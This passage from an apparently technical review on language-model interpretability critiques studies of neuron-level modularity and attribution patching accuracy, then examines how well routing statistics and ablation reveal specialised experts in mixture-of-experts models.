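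In a later analysis, *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) report that the error comes mainly from how the rest of the network responds to the change, and that its size can hardly be predicted from a component's own activation function. They tested models with up to 9 billion weights on several tasks. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7 and 69 per cent of the range of true effects. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked seventh by its true effect and 27th by attribution patching.

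Most of those figures concern attention heads, and attribution patching is much more accurate for neurons. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, replaced every neuron in three layers of Gemma-2-9B one at a time. On three tasks, the errors of attribution patching added up to between 1.4 and 1.8 per cent of the total effect. In Qwen3-32B, which is about the size of the models Han and colleagues used, the error was at most 2 per cent on two tasks, and exact measurements of 16 neurons per layer brought it below 2 per cent on the third. Han and colleagues also took activations after the activation function, where Zhang and colleagues found that the response is nearly linear. Attribution patching is therefore probably a good proxy for the effect of a single neuron in Han and colleagues' study.

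Attribution patching is not this accurate for every model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested it on two models that control robots. In one, its estimates correlated with the exact effects at 0.946. In the other, it predicted the largest positive effect for changes to directions in the instructions, but exact replacement gave a negative effect for those changes.

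Zhang and colleagues point out that accurate estimates for single neurons also don't guarantee an accurate prediction of what happens when many neurons are changed together. Han and colleagues dealt with this by ablating each group directly. Ablation can confirm that the selected neurons matter, but it cannot identify important neurons that the ranking missed.

### Neurons that tasks share

Han and colleagues collected 46 tasks in four domains, each corresponding to a network that neuroscientists have identified in the human brain. Eight tasks test language, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Twenty test formal reasoning, including arithmetic, logic and predicting the output of computer code. Nine test physical reasoning, such as whether an object floats, and nine test social reasoning, such as how someone feels after losing a competition. The six models have between 24 and 123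 billion weights. For each task, the team kept only the question pairs on which the model answered both versions correctly, then selected the top 0.1 per cent of neurons (1,311 to 2,523, depending on the model).

They then calculated the Jaccard overlap between the neuron sets of every two tasks, meaning the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The average was 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. For two sets of 2,000 neurons, these averages correspond to about 460 shared neurons within a domain and 117 across domains. Two random sets of 2,000 neurons from a model with 2 million would share about two neurons on average.

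By these counts, tasks in different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance, so the domains are not fully separate. Even two tasks from the same domain share less than a quarter of their neurons, so the tasks in a domain do not all use one fixed set of neurons.

The team also let a clustering algorithm sort the tasks into four groups by overlap and compared the result with the four domains. They used the adjusted Rand index, which takes every pair of tasks and checks whether both groupings agree that the pair belongs together or apart:

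index = (share of pairs in agreement − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

The grouping based on neuron overlaps scored 0.78, on a scale where identical groupings score 1 and random ones about 0. The algorithm had to produce four groups, so this shows that the best four-way division resembles the domains, but not that four is the natural number of groups.

### Ablating one task's neurons during another task

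To test cause and effect, Han and colleagues ablated the top neurons for one task while the model did a different task. For example, they might ablate the top subtraction neurons while the model judged whether a rubber duck floats. The replacement values came from the other half of the second task's minimal pair, in which the object was an iron chain, which sinks. There are 2,070 such combinations. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when both tasks belonged to the same domain and 2.5 points when they belonged to different domains.

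| Domain of the ablated neurons | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost, same domain | Accuracy lost, other domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 44.3 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 10.6 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The average of 25.9 points depends heavily on formal reasoning, whose 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 combinations of tasks from the same domain. Giving each domain equal weight lowers the average to 19.1 points. Some formal tasks are also close variants of one another, such as the same kind of addition in digits and in words, and very likely use many of the same neurons.

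The evidence is weakest for social reasoning. Ablating social neurons lowered scores on other social tasks by 7.9 points and on tasks in other domains by 2.0 points, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.074). Ablating neurons from other domains lowered scores on social tasks by 3.7 points, about half as much as ablating social neurons did. The differences for physical reasoning were statistically significant, but its neurons overlapped the most with those of other domains.

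### What the controls rule out

To test whether the pattern came from the prompts, the team repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights and fails nearly all the reasoning tasks. The overlap within domains was still 2.7 times the overlap across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, which GPT-2 can do, the ratio fell to 1.6. The prompts alone therefore do not produce the full pattern. But GPT-2 gives the same answer to both prompts in most reasoning pairs, which leaves little difference for attribution patching to explain. The control is therefore weaker evidence about whether a capable model has to be modular.

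Tasks in the same domain also have similar wording. For instance, seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples. Han and colleagues therefore also clustered the tasks by prompt similarity. The best of four similarity measures, a model trained to compare the meanings of sentences, scored 0.39 on the adjusted Rand index, compared with 0.78 for clustering by shared neurons.

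They also used regression to test whether tasks in the same domain share more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict. The tasks do, but the extra overlap is smaller when the similarity measure captures meaning better. It was between 0.38 and 0.47 standard deviations with the three simpler measures and 0.14 with the sentence model. A fair part of the domain pattern may therefore come from similarities in the prompts' meaning.

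The choice of 0.1 per cent affects the size of the result more than its direction. In the table below, the overlaps are averages over the six models, and the accuracy figures are for Qwen2.5-32B alone, with each domain weighted equally. The chance column is calculated for sets drawn at random from the whole network.

| Neurons selected per task | Overlap within domain | Overlap across domains | Chance overlap | Accuracy lost, same domain | Accuracy lost, other domains |
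|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

When each set contains 5 per cent of neurons, the overlap within domains is only 1.4 times the overlap across them. Han and colleagues note that large sets overlap more by chance, but chance explains only about a quarter of the 10.2 per cent overlap. The neurons with the highest scores are the most specific to a domain, and those further down the ranking serve many kinds of task.

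All three kinds of ablation gave effects in the same direction, but of very different sizes. These are the points of accuracy that Qwen2.5-32B lost on other tasks in the same domain:

| Domain | Counterfactual replacement | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

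Counterfactual replacement inserts a signal for the wrong answer, so the large losses in the first column measure how strongly the neurons can influence the model's answers. Mean and zero ablation remove what a neuron contributes, so the other two columns come closer to measuring how much the model depends on the neurons. Under these ablations, the model does nearly as well on physical and social tasks.

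Han and colleagues compared their results with ablating the neurons of other domains and with shuffled domain labels, but did not report ablating random neurons. Using other domains' neurons is a demanding test of selectivity, because those neurons all matter for something. However, the 2.5-point loss across domains has no random baseline. If ablating random sets of the same size causes no loss, the 2.5 points measure real coupling between domains, but if it causes just as much loss, there is no sign of coupling.

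### Domain share

Armstrong and colleagues chose neurons by how active they are on each kind of text. They ran three smaller models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights, on questions in four subject areas: quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. For each neuron, they averaged the size of its activation over all the tokens in a subject's questions, then calculated

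domain share = average activation on one domain / sum of its averages on all domains

A neuron with averages of 1.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 has a share of 1.2/2.0, or 60 per cent, for the first subject. A neuron with no preference has a 25 per cent share for each. The team counted a neuron as strongly selective if one of its shares exceeded 60 per cent. They excluded the most active 0.1 per cent of neurons because these are active on every kind of text, and ablating them damages performance on all of it.

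None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models passed the threshold, and 99 per cent of them had no share above 38.8 per cent. The team set to zero the 2 per cent of neurons with the highest share for each subject, and subtracted the damage caused by zeroing an equal number of random neurons.

The average net damage was between 0.12 and 0.18 accuracy points on the neurons' own subject and between 0.03 and 0.08 on the others. Armstrong and colleagues call the damage matrices flat, which is a little strong, because the neurons harmed their own subject more. But the ratio was never above 2.4, and the neurons for elementary science harmed every subject.

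The neuron sets for different subjects had a Jaccard overlap of at most 1.7 per cent. However, a neuron's shares add up to 100 per cent, so a high share for one subject leaves little for the others, and sets chosen this way would be nearly disjoint in almost any network. Attribution patching scores each task independently, so a neuron can rank highly for several tasks. Low overlap is therefore more informative in Han and colleagues' results.

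### Decodable but not separable

Armstrong and colleagues found no selective neurons, but they could identify the subject from the activations more than 85 per cent of the time using a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of activations.

Both results can hold because a probe can combine many weak signals. Suppose 400 neurons vary independently, and each is a tenth of a standard deviation more active on biology than on physics. Any one of them is almost useless for telling the subjects apart. But when their activations are added up, the difference between subjects grows in proportion to the number of neurons, while the random variation grows only with its square root. The sums for the two subjects are therefore 400 × 0.1 / √400 = 2 standard deviations apart, and a cut-off halfway between them gives the right answer 84 per cent of the time.

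Researchers can decode a property in this way even when it does not belong to any part they could remove. Ablating those 400 neurons would also disrupt whatever else they do, and other neurons may carry the same weak signal. Probe accuracy is therefore a poor proxy for modularity.

### Languages and code

The same team then replaced the subjects with English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, and the results changed sharply. Between 0.65 and 1.14 per cent of neurons now had a share above 60 per cent. Damage here is the rise in negative log-likelihood, in nats per token, beyond that from random neurons:

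| Model | Neurons above 60% | Damage to own domain | Damage to other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.14% | 1.82 | −0.012 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65% | 2.19 | −0.060 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.84% | 3.37 | +0.006 |

The damage matrices are almost perfectly diagonal, which is strong evidence of separable parts. Zeroing the neurons for one language ruins the model's predictions in that language but affects its predictions in other languages about as much as zeroing random neurons does. In Mistral-7B, zeroing the Chinese neurons raised the loss by 8.58 nats on Chinese and by 0.013 on English.

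Armstrong and colleagues summarise their result with ratios from 37:1 to above 500:1, but these add little because they divide by numbers close to 0. If Mistral-7B's average of 0.006 nats had been a trivial 0.01 nats higher, its ratio would have fallen from about 560 to about 210. In the other two models the denominator is negative, meaning that the ablation did slightly less harm than a random one. The average can also hide larger effects that cancel out. Han and colleagues' ratio of 44.3 for language neurons has the same weakness, since it divides by about half a point of accuracy.

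The random baseline is also flawed because the team drew only one random set per experiment, so they could not estimate how much the damage varies from draw to draw. They also drew it from the whole network, while the Spanish and Chinese neurons lie mostly in the last layers. Those layers turn the model's internal state into words, so part of the separation between languages may be a separation between vocabularies.

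They also tested the ablated models on 150 school-level maths problems written in English. The table gives the percentage solved:

| Model | No ablation | Random | English | Code | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.7 | 36.0 | 37.3 | 18.7 | 32.0 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 37.3 | 29.3 | 16.0 | 5.3 | 29.3 | 19.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.7 | 34.0 | 32.0 | 18.0 | 30.7 | 34.7 |

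Zeroing random neurons raised Qwen's score by 5.3 points. With 150 problems, the standard error of a score is about 4 points, so this may be chance. Removing the code neurons lowered the score by 17.3 points relative to the random set but only 12.0 relative to the intact model. Using the raised baseline therefore makes the effect look larger, although the researchers describe Qwen's results as conservative because they use it.

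Removing code neurons still caused a large loss in every model, 16 to 24 points more than removing random neurons. Maths problems written in English depend on neurons that the team identified by their activity on programs. A matrix with columns only for English, Spanish, Chinese and code cannot show this dependence. Han and colleagues also found that arithmetic and code tasks share many neurons.

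### Neurons chosen by activation preference

Armstrong and colleagues succeeded with languages even though they selected neurons by activity. A similar method failed in Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, who studied English, Vietnamese and Chinese in Llama-2-7B. They took an earlier method, LAPE, which selects the neurons that are more likely to be active on one language than on others. They compared it with their own method, CRANE, which traces the model's output score backwards and divides it among the neurons in proportion to what each contributed. CRANE selects neurons whose contributions are concentrated in a few texts of one language. Le and Li set the selected neurons to zero and did the same to an equal number of random ones. The table shows the points of accuracy lost on multiple-choice tests:

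| Target language | LAPE, own language | Random, own language | CRANE, own language | CRANE, worst loss on another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 3.3 | 11.0 | 9.1 (Vietnamese) |
| Vietnamese | −1.1 | 1.2 | 14.9 | 10.6 (English) |
| Chinese | 0.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 3.8 (Vietnamese) |

Zeroing the neurons that LAPE selected did less damage than zeroing random neurons for all three languages, and zeroing the Vietnamese ones slightly improved the model's Vietnamese.

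CRANE did much better for English and Vietnamese, but its neurons were only mildly selective. Removing the Vietnamese neurons lowered scores by 14.9 points on Vietnamese and 10.6 on English, the worst-affected other language, for a selectivity ratio of 1.4. For Chinese, removing CRANE's neurons did less harm than removing random ones. Le and Li describe the specialisation as selective but not exclusive, which fits the English and Vietnamese results but overstates the Chinese one.

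It is not clear why choosing neurons by activity worked in one study and failed in the other. The teams used different formulas, models and tests. Armstrong and colleagues measured how well the model predicts running text, while the other study's multiple-choice test requires little writing in the language. Test format cannot be the whole explanation, because LAPE's neurons also made little difference to open-ended answers. In the chat version of the model, whose answers were good enough for a decline to be visible, zeroing the Chinese set lowered the score for Chinese answers only from 6.8 to 6.7 out of 10.

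### Why the two studies differ

| | Han and colleagues | Armstrong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons selected by | estimated effect on the answer | average activity |
| Text | minimal pairs, last token only | whole questions or passages, all tokens |
| Domains | four kinds of mental task | four academic subjects; three languages and code |
| Share of neurons ablated | 0.1% | 2% |
| Replacement value | taken from the other prompt | zero |
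| Compared with | neurons of other domains | one random set |
| Model size | 24 to 123 billion weights | 1.5 to 7 billion weights |

How the domains are drawn is the best-tested explanation. Armstrong and colleagues kept the same models and selection method and changed only the domains and the measure of damage, and the matrix went from nearly flat to nearly diagonal. They infer that separate neurons form only where the training data was already divided at the level of tokens, as it is between Chinese and English, but they did not test this by training a model on differently divided data. Han and colleagues' results are a partial counterexample, since their physical and social tasks are both in plain English and still show some separation, though it is the weakest they found.

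Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared five tasks about the form of language, such as grammar, with five about its use, such as reasoning. The circuits for the grammar tasks overlapped little with the others, but they did not overlap especially with one another, so overlap did not indicate a single grammar module. The grammar circuits were, however, similar in which tasks they could perform. Han and colleagues object that the category of use combines abilities that the brain keeps apart. An academic subject may also combine separate abilities, since a physics question can require arithmetic, factual recall and careful reading.

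The use of minimal pairs could also explain much of the difference, but neither team tested this. The prompts in a pair share their grammar, topic and format, so subtracting one activation from the other removes most of the activity from processing ordinary English. An average over a whole biology question keeps all of that activity, and a small set of neurons that matters for the answer could be lost among the thousands that process the sentence. But a minimal pair tests only one narrow contrast, and no single-word change would obviously isolate biomedical knowledge.

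The effect of the selection method is only partly known. Le and Li compared selecting neurons by activity with selecting them by contribution, using the same model and equal numbers of neurons, and contribution did better for two of the three languages. They did not test academic subjects. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a method based on gradients or contributions might find neurons that theirs missed.

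Han and colleagues varied the number of neurons they ablated in Qwen2.5-32B. Damage within a domain was nine times the damage elsewhere at 0.1 per cent of neurons, 4.7 times at 1 per cent and 2.6 times at 5 per cent. At the 2 per cent that Armstrong and colleagues used, the ratio would probably lie between 4.7 and 2.6, not far above the maximum of 2.4 that Armstrong and colleagues found for subjects. The two teams used different baselines and replacement values, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that part of their disagreement comes from how many neurons each ablated.

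The effect of model size remains untested. Among Han and colleagues' six models, selectivity did not rise steadily with size, and GPT-2, the only small one, could not do the reasoning tasks. In the other study, damage to the neurons' own language grew from the smallest model to the largest, but the models also came from different families. Both teams used Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion weights in one study and 32 and 72 billion in the other. Running both selection methods on both sets of domains in Qwen2.5 models of several sizes would separate the effect of size from the effect of the method.

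## Routing statistics in mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model seems to spare researchers the trouble of grouping neurons. Engineers have already divided each layer into experts, and anyone who runs the model can record which experts the router picks for each token. At each layer, the router scores every expert and converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Only the few experts with the highest weights run, and the layer computes

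output = sum over chosen experts *i* of *gᵢ* × *Eᵢ*(*x*)

Here *x* is the token's list of numbers, *Eᵢ*(*x*) is the output of expert *i*, and *gᵢ* is that expert's routing weight. The other experts contribute nothing to that token.

Routing records seem to show a model's modules directly. An expert that runs on 40 per cent of medical tokens and 5 per cent of others, for example, might be called the medical expert. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) applies this reasoning to languages, and counts an expert as exclusive to a language if that language dominates its routing frequency. Engineers use similar statistics to choose which experts to prune.

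The formula shows that such a map can mislead, because an expert's contribution depends on the length of its output as well as its weight. An expert with a weight of 0.1 and an output of length 20 adds a vector of length 2 to the residual stream, while an expert with a weight of 0.3 and an output of length 5 adds only 1.5. Even a large contribution may have little effect on the model's output if later layers don't use it.

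Training does not ensure that frequently used experts are useful either. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, point out that the training loss scores only the route the model took. Training usually also includes a load-balancing penalty that encourages even use of the experts. Because this penalty depends on overall routing statistics, an expert can receive many tokens without being the best choice for them.

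### Comparing the top-ranked and bottom-ranked experts

Engmann and colleagues used ablation to test four usage statistics, which they calculated for every expert over Wikipedia text. They tested each statistic at five layers in each of three models (OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite), for a total of 60 tests.

Each test used 200 token positions. At each position, the team used the statistic to rank the experts that the router had chosen for that token. They set the output of the top-ranked expert to zero and recorded how much worse the model predicted the next token. Then they restored it and did the same with the bottom-ranked expert. If the statistic indicates importance, removing the top-ranked expert should usually harm the prediction more.

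Engmann and colleagues measured the difference with Cohen's *d*, the average difference in damage divided by the standard deviation of the differences. If the differences followed a bell curve, a *d* of 0.23 would mean that the top-ranked expert mattered more at about 59 per cent of positions, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The averages and counts below are calculated from the effect sizes they report for each test.

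| Quantity used to rank the experts | Largest *d* | Average *d* | Tests with *d* above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens that use the expert | 0.163 | 0.03 | 10 of 15 |
| Size of the expert's activations | 0.157 | 0.06 | 14 of 15 |
| Average routing weight when chosen | 0.129 | 0.01 | 8 of 15 |
| Variability of the expert's activations | 0.222 | 0.06 | 12 of 15 |
| Control: routing weight on this token | 0.231 | 0.08 | 13 of 15 |

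With 20 tests per model, some would look significant by chance. The team therefore required a p-value below 0.0025 and agreement with the Wilcoxon test, which uses ranks and is less sensitive to extreme values. None of the 60 tests met both conditions. The closest was activation variability in the last layer of Qwen1.5-MoE, with a *d* of 0.222 and a p-value of 0.002, but its Wilcoxon p-value was 0.036.

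The control replaced the average statistics with the weight that the router gave each expert on the token being tested. It had a significant effect only in the last layer of OLMoE (*d* = 0.231, p = 0.0013). Engmann and colleagues take this as evidence that 200 positions are enough to detect a real signal. But the Wilcoxon p-value for the same result was 0.019, above the threshold of 0.01 they set for the control. They discarded a Qwen1.5-MoE result of almost the same size under a rule that would also exclude this one.

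Without a clear positive result from the control, the test may have been too weak to find small effects. With 200 positions and a threshold of 0.0025, an effect needs a *d* of about 0.27 to have an 80 per cent chance of passing. The table also shows signs of a weak relationship. Ranking experts by the size of their activations gave a positive *d* in 14 of 15 tests, and the average is more than three standard errors above zero if the tests are independent. They may not be, since different layers could have used the same positions.

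Such a relationship would be of little practical use, because an average *d* of 0.06 means that the statistic picks the more important of the two experts at about 52 positions in 100. Engmann and colleagues claim that no statistic has a reliably positive effect, and their data support this. They do not claim that the effects are exactly zero.

### Removing seven of eight experts

A second experiment helps explain the weak results. At 500 positions per layer, the team removed OLMoE's active experts cumulatively, starting with the one with the highest routing weight. The table gives the average rise in loss, in nats, for layers numbered from 0 to 15.

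| Layer | 1 removed | 2 removed | 4 removed | 7 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.028 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.051 | 0.068 |
| 7 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.054 | 0.070 |
| 9 | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.073 | 0.083 |
| 15 | 0.082 | 0.155 | 0.290 | 0.431 |

In the layers tested up to layer 9, removing seven of the eight active experts increased the loss by no more than 0.083 nats on average, so the choice of which one to remove can hardly matter. Engmann and colleagues conclude that pruning by routing statistics works in these layers because almost any choice of experts would work.

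The last layer is more sensitive, but only on some tokens. With seven experts removed, the median rise in loss was below 0.02 nats, but the loss rose by at least 2.6 nats at the worst 5 per cent of positions. A sample of 200 positions would contain only about ten of these, which makes any ranking of experts hard to test.

The experiment does not show that the eight experts are copies of one another, because for most tokens the whole layer may contribute little that the rest of the network cannot supply. Removing all eight experts would have helped to separate these explanations, but the experiment removed only seven.

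The choice of experts also matters. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) kept eight experts active per token but chose them at random. This raised perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by 1,667 per cent, or about 2.9 nats. Keeping the router's choices and discarding only the weights it assigned them raised perplexity by 49.7 per cent, or 0.4 nats. A wrongly chosen expert adds an unsuitable signal, whereas zeroing an expert only removes its contribution, so random replacement and zeroing can give very different impressions of how much routing matters.

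Engmann and colleagues also ablated one expert at one position at a time, whereas engineers delete experts permanently and then usually retrain the model. Their results therefore do not show whether routing statistics are useful for pruning followed by retraining. All three models activate only 6.7 to 12.5 per cent of their experts per token, and routing statistics might work better in models with less redundancy.

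*Attribution-Guided and Coverage-Maximized Pruning for Structural MoE Compression* (2026) removed whole experts from Qwen1.5-MoE and compared the rise in loss with each expert's routing probability and token count. Both statistics often matched the rise in loss badly, and some of the experts the router selected were noisy or even harmful. At least in this model, the mismatch therefore occurs for whole experts as well as single tokens.

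### Six families of experts in Command A+

A single expert may be too small a unit for a broad ability, so Salomone and colleagues ablated groups of 16 in Command A+. They chose each group in advance by lift, which compares how much routing an expert receives on one subject with how much it receives in general.

The lenient rule applies the two earlier tests to the measured values. A group's damage, in nats, must exceed the threshold from random sets of 16, and its selectivity ratio must be at least 3. The strict rule allows for sampling error by using 95 per cent confidence intervals. The lower bound for the group's own damage must exceed the random threshold, and a third of that lower bound must exceed the upper bound for the worst side effect.

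| Experts for | Damage to own subject (95% interval) | Random threshold | Worst damage elsewhere | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 (1.73–1.86) | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | pass | pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 (1.23–1.36) | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | pass | fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 (0.59–0.67) | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | fail | fail |
| Maths | 0.37 (0.33–0.41) | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | pass | fail |
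| Code | 0.49 (0.39–0.61) | 0.08 | 0.17 (maths) | fail | fail |
| General reasoning | 0.10 (0.05–0.16) | 0.19 | not reported | fail | fail |

Five of the six groups did more damage than the random sets, so lift finds experts that matter, but it is a much poorer guide to selectivity. Only Arabic passed the strict rule. Three groups passed the lenient one, but that count is uncertain because Spanish passed by 0.002 nats and code failed by 0.009, margins far smaller than the sampling error.

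Failing the strict rule doesn't show that a group is entangled with others. Removing the maths experts caused little side damage, only 0.08 nats, but the group failed because the samples were too small to rule out a larger effect. The Arabic experts passed, but this doesn't show that they are independent, since removing them raised the loss on English by 0.43 nats, which multiplies the model's perplexity in English by about 1.5. The comparison covers only similar subjects, so the table would not show whether the Arabic experts matter for maths or code.

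### How the verdicts changed with the measurement

Salomone and colleagues scored the same ablations in several ways, and three of the groups changed verdict.

The Spanish expert group looked selective on a set of translated passages, but on Wikipedia articles, removing it also harmed performance on Arabic. The Spanish and Arabic groups share only two of their 16 experts, and the team did not test whether those two caused the damage. When they repeated the experiment with the full-precision model instead of the compressed version used for the main results, the Spanish group narrowly failed the lenient rule. The Arabic group still passed both rules, with almost the same damage as before (1.81 nats).

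Maths experts looked selective when Salomone and colleagues measured how well the model predicted the text of correct solutions. When the model had to solve the problems itself, removing these experts lowered its accuracy by 16 percentage points on maths and 11 on a test of general reasoning. The team suggests that both tasks use shared reasoning, which predicting text barely exercises. This is plausible, but the maths test had only 25 problems, so the 16-point fall amounts to four problems.

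Code experts showed the opposite pattern. Removing them left accuracy on 60 programming problems unchanged but raised the loss on the text of such problems by 1.29 nats and on maths by 0.62 nats. The experts clearly process code, but 60 problems are too few to show that the model can program without them.

The choice of groups may also have hidden some specialisation. Salomone and colleagues seem to identify experts by number alone, since they list the two shared by Spanish and Arabic as 30 and 86 and block the chosen numbers at every layer. But experts with the same number in different layers have separate weights, and nothing in training pushes them towards the same function. If the groups were formed this way, each one mixes specialised experts with unrelated ones, which would make selective groups harder to find.

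The team also ran a positive control on Qwen3-30B-A3B, in which earlier researchers had found separate experts for languages and tasks. In that model, the sets of most-used experts for two languages had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.60, compared with 0.19 for a language and a task. In Command A+, the overlap was 0.49 between languages and 0.40 between languages and other abilities.

This shows that their routing analysis can detect separate usage. But the paper reports no ablations for Qwen3-30B-A3B, so the control does not show that their ablation test would detect a module there. They also ran no negative control (a model known to have no modules), which could show how often the test finds modules that do not exist.

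### Separate experts for languages and tasks

The earlier finding about Qwen3-30B-A3B comes from *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* by Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), who studied this model and three others, including OLMoE. They scored each expert by subtracting its usage on general English text from its usage on another kind of text. An expert that the router chose for 50 per cent of tokens in maths problems and 15 per cent in general English scores 0.35 for maths. They counted an expert as multilingual if its score passed the threshold for any language other than English, and as a task expert if its score did so for maths or medicine.

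With a threshold of 0.3 or more, no expert in any of the four models belonged to both groups. Bandarkar and colleagues describe this as convincing evidence that models separate language from tasks, but they don't report how much overlap chance would produce. The task-expert sets they later used for interventions contained 2 to 23 experts, while Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144. Sets that small will often have no members in common by chance.

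Their interventions are stronger evidence. They identified the maths experts on English problems, then raised the router's scores for those experts while the model solved maths problems in ten other languages. Accuracy rose from 76.4 to 78.0 per cent in Qwen3-30B-A3B, from 57.5 to 58.9 in Phi-3.5-MoE and from 68.9 to 71.5 in gpt-oss-20b. Gains in medicine were between 0.7 and 1.0 points.

The method worked only in the middle layers, where the router treats different languages most alike. *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation* (2026) largely confirms this layer pattern. Switching off multilingual experts in the middle layers or task experts in the early and late layers did little harm, but switching off task experts in the middle layers and multilingual experts in the early and late layers caused a large drop in performance.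 The usage statistics therefore predicted some effects of interventions.

The gains are small, however, and the team tuned the settings separately for each model, which may explain part of the improvement. Boosting the maths experts also slightly lowered scores on English maths in all three models. Making an expert more active can show that it helps with maths, but not that it is used only for maths.

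Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, seem to contradict this separation. They grouped multiple-choice questions into nine fields, such as physics and law, and found that the most-used experts were nearly the same in every field, with an average Jaccard overlap of about 0.87. In the layers they list, a group of two to five experts, which they call a "standing committee", received 30 to 70 per cent of the total routing weight.

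Both teams studied Qwen3-30B-A3B and OLMoE, and both findings can be true of the same model. Wang and colleagues ranked experts by total use, so their lists consist mostly of experts used for every subject. Bandarkar and colleagues subtracted ordinary use, which removes those experts. By default, Wang and colleagues also recorded routing at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts often end with the same words, so some of the overlap may come from the prompt format.

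Masking a committee of experts used heavily across subjects in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite cut the share of correct answers from 39 per cent to between 3 and 12 per cent, depending on the layer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare this with masking random experts or equally heavily used ones. In Command A+, masking up to 32 of the most widely shared experts lowered the score on a reasoning test by only about 11 points. Heavy use across subjects may therefore indicate that an expert is critical in one model but redundant in another.

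### Narrow jobs and single-neuron experts

Subjects may be too broad to match what an expert does. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) conclude in *The Expert Strikes Back* that experts specialise in narrow operations. For example, one expert in OLMoE's last layer makes closing brackets in LaTeX more likely, and another in an early layer completes chemical word endings such as "-amine".

A language model wrote a one-sentence label for each expert from the 20 passages containing the expert's largest contributions to the residual stream, measured as the routing weight times the length of the expert's output vector. A second pass tested whether the label could separate ten passages on which the expert was active from ten on which it was not. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8. F1 combines the share of passages predicted active that are active with the share of active passages that are correctly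 predicted, and has a maximum of 1.

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, showed that this score depends heavily on the test. With ten active and ten inactive passages, a label that always predicts activity already scores 0.67. They tested the same labelling method on 15 active and 85 inactive passages per expert, where always predicting activity scores 0.26. They also drew the active passages from the expert's ordinary use instead of its strongest contributions, and told the scoring model to be stricter. In this test, the labels scored 0.31 on OLMoE and 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b. A label that describes an expert's strongest activity well can evidently be a poor description of most of its work.

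Lasy and colleagues argue that each expert serves many unrelated narrow topics. One expert, for example, handled both C preprocessor directives and herbs and spices. For every expert, they found the 20 learned features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and sorted all features into about 50 topics. An expert's 20 features covered about 11 topics on average. Random features would cover about 17 and a fully specialised expert's features would cover one, so experts are roughly a third of the way from random to fully specialised.

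Herbst and colleagues tried to confirm their labels with a test they call causal. For each of 30 experts in OLMoE, they wrote new sentences that should trigger the expert and lead it to promote a particular word. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to that word. In about 80 per cent of cases, the router did not pick the expert at all on sentences written for other experts. But the test calculates an expert's contribution from its output without switching the expert off, so it does not show whether the model needs the expert.

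In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained a small language model with 8 layers of 1,024 single-neuron experts, then switched experts off. The router places tokens and experts in a shared space and picks the experts closest to each token. For a prompt about a patient diagnosed with a serious illness, removing one expert in a late layer cut the probability that the next word was "brain" from 15.6 to 3.9 per cent.

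They also blocked one expert in each of four categories and measured the change in the probability of words from that category:

| Category | Change when its expert was blocked | Change when a random expert was blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Time | −33.7% | 0.0% |
| Places | −23.2% | 0.0% |
| Numbers | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Linking words | −0.4% | 0.0% |

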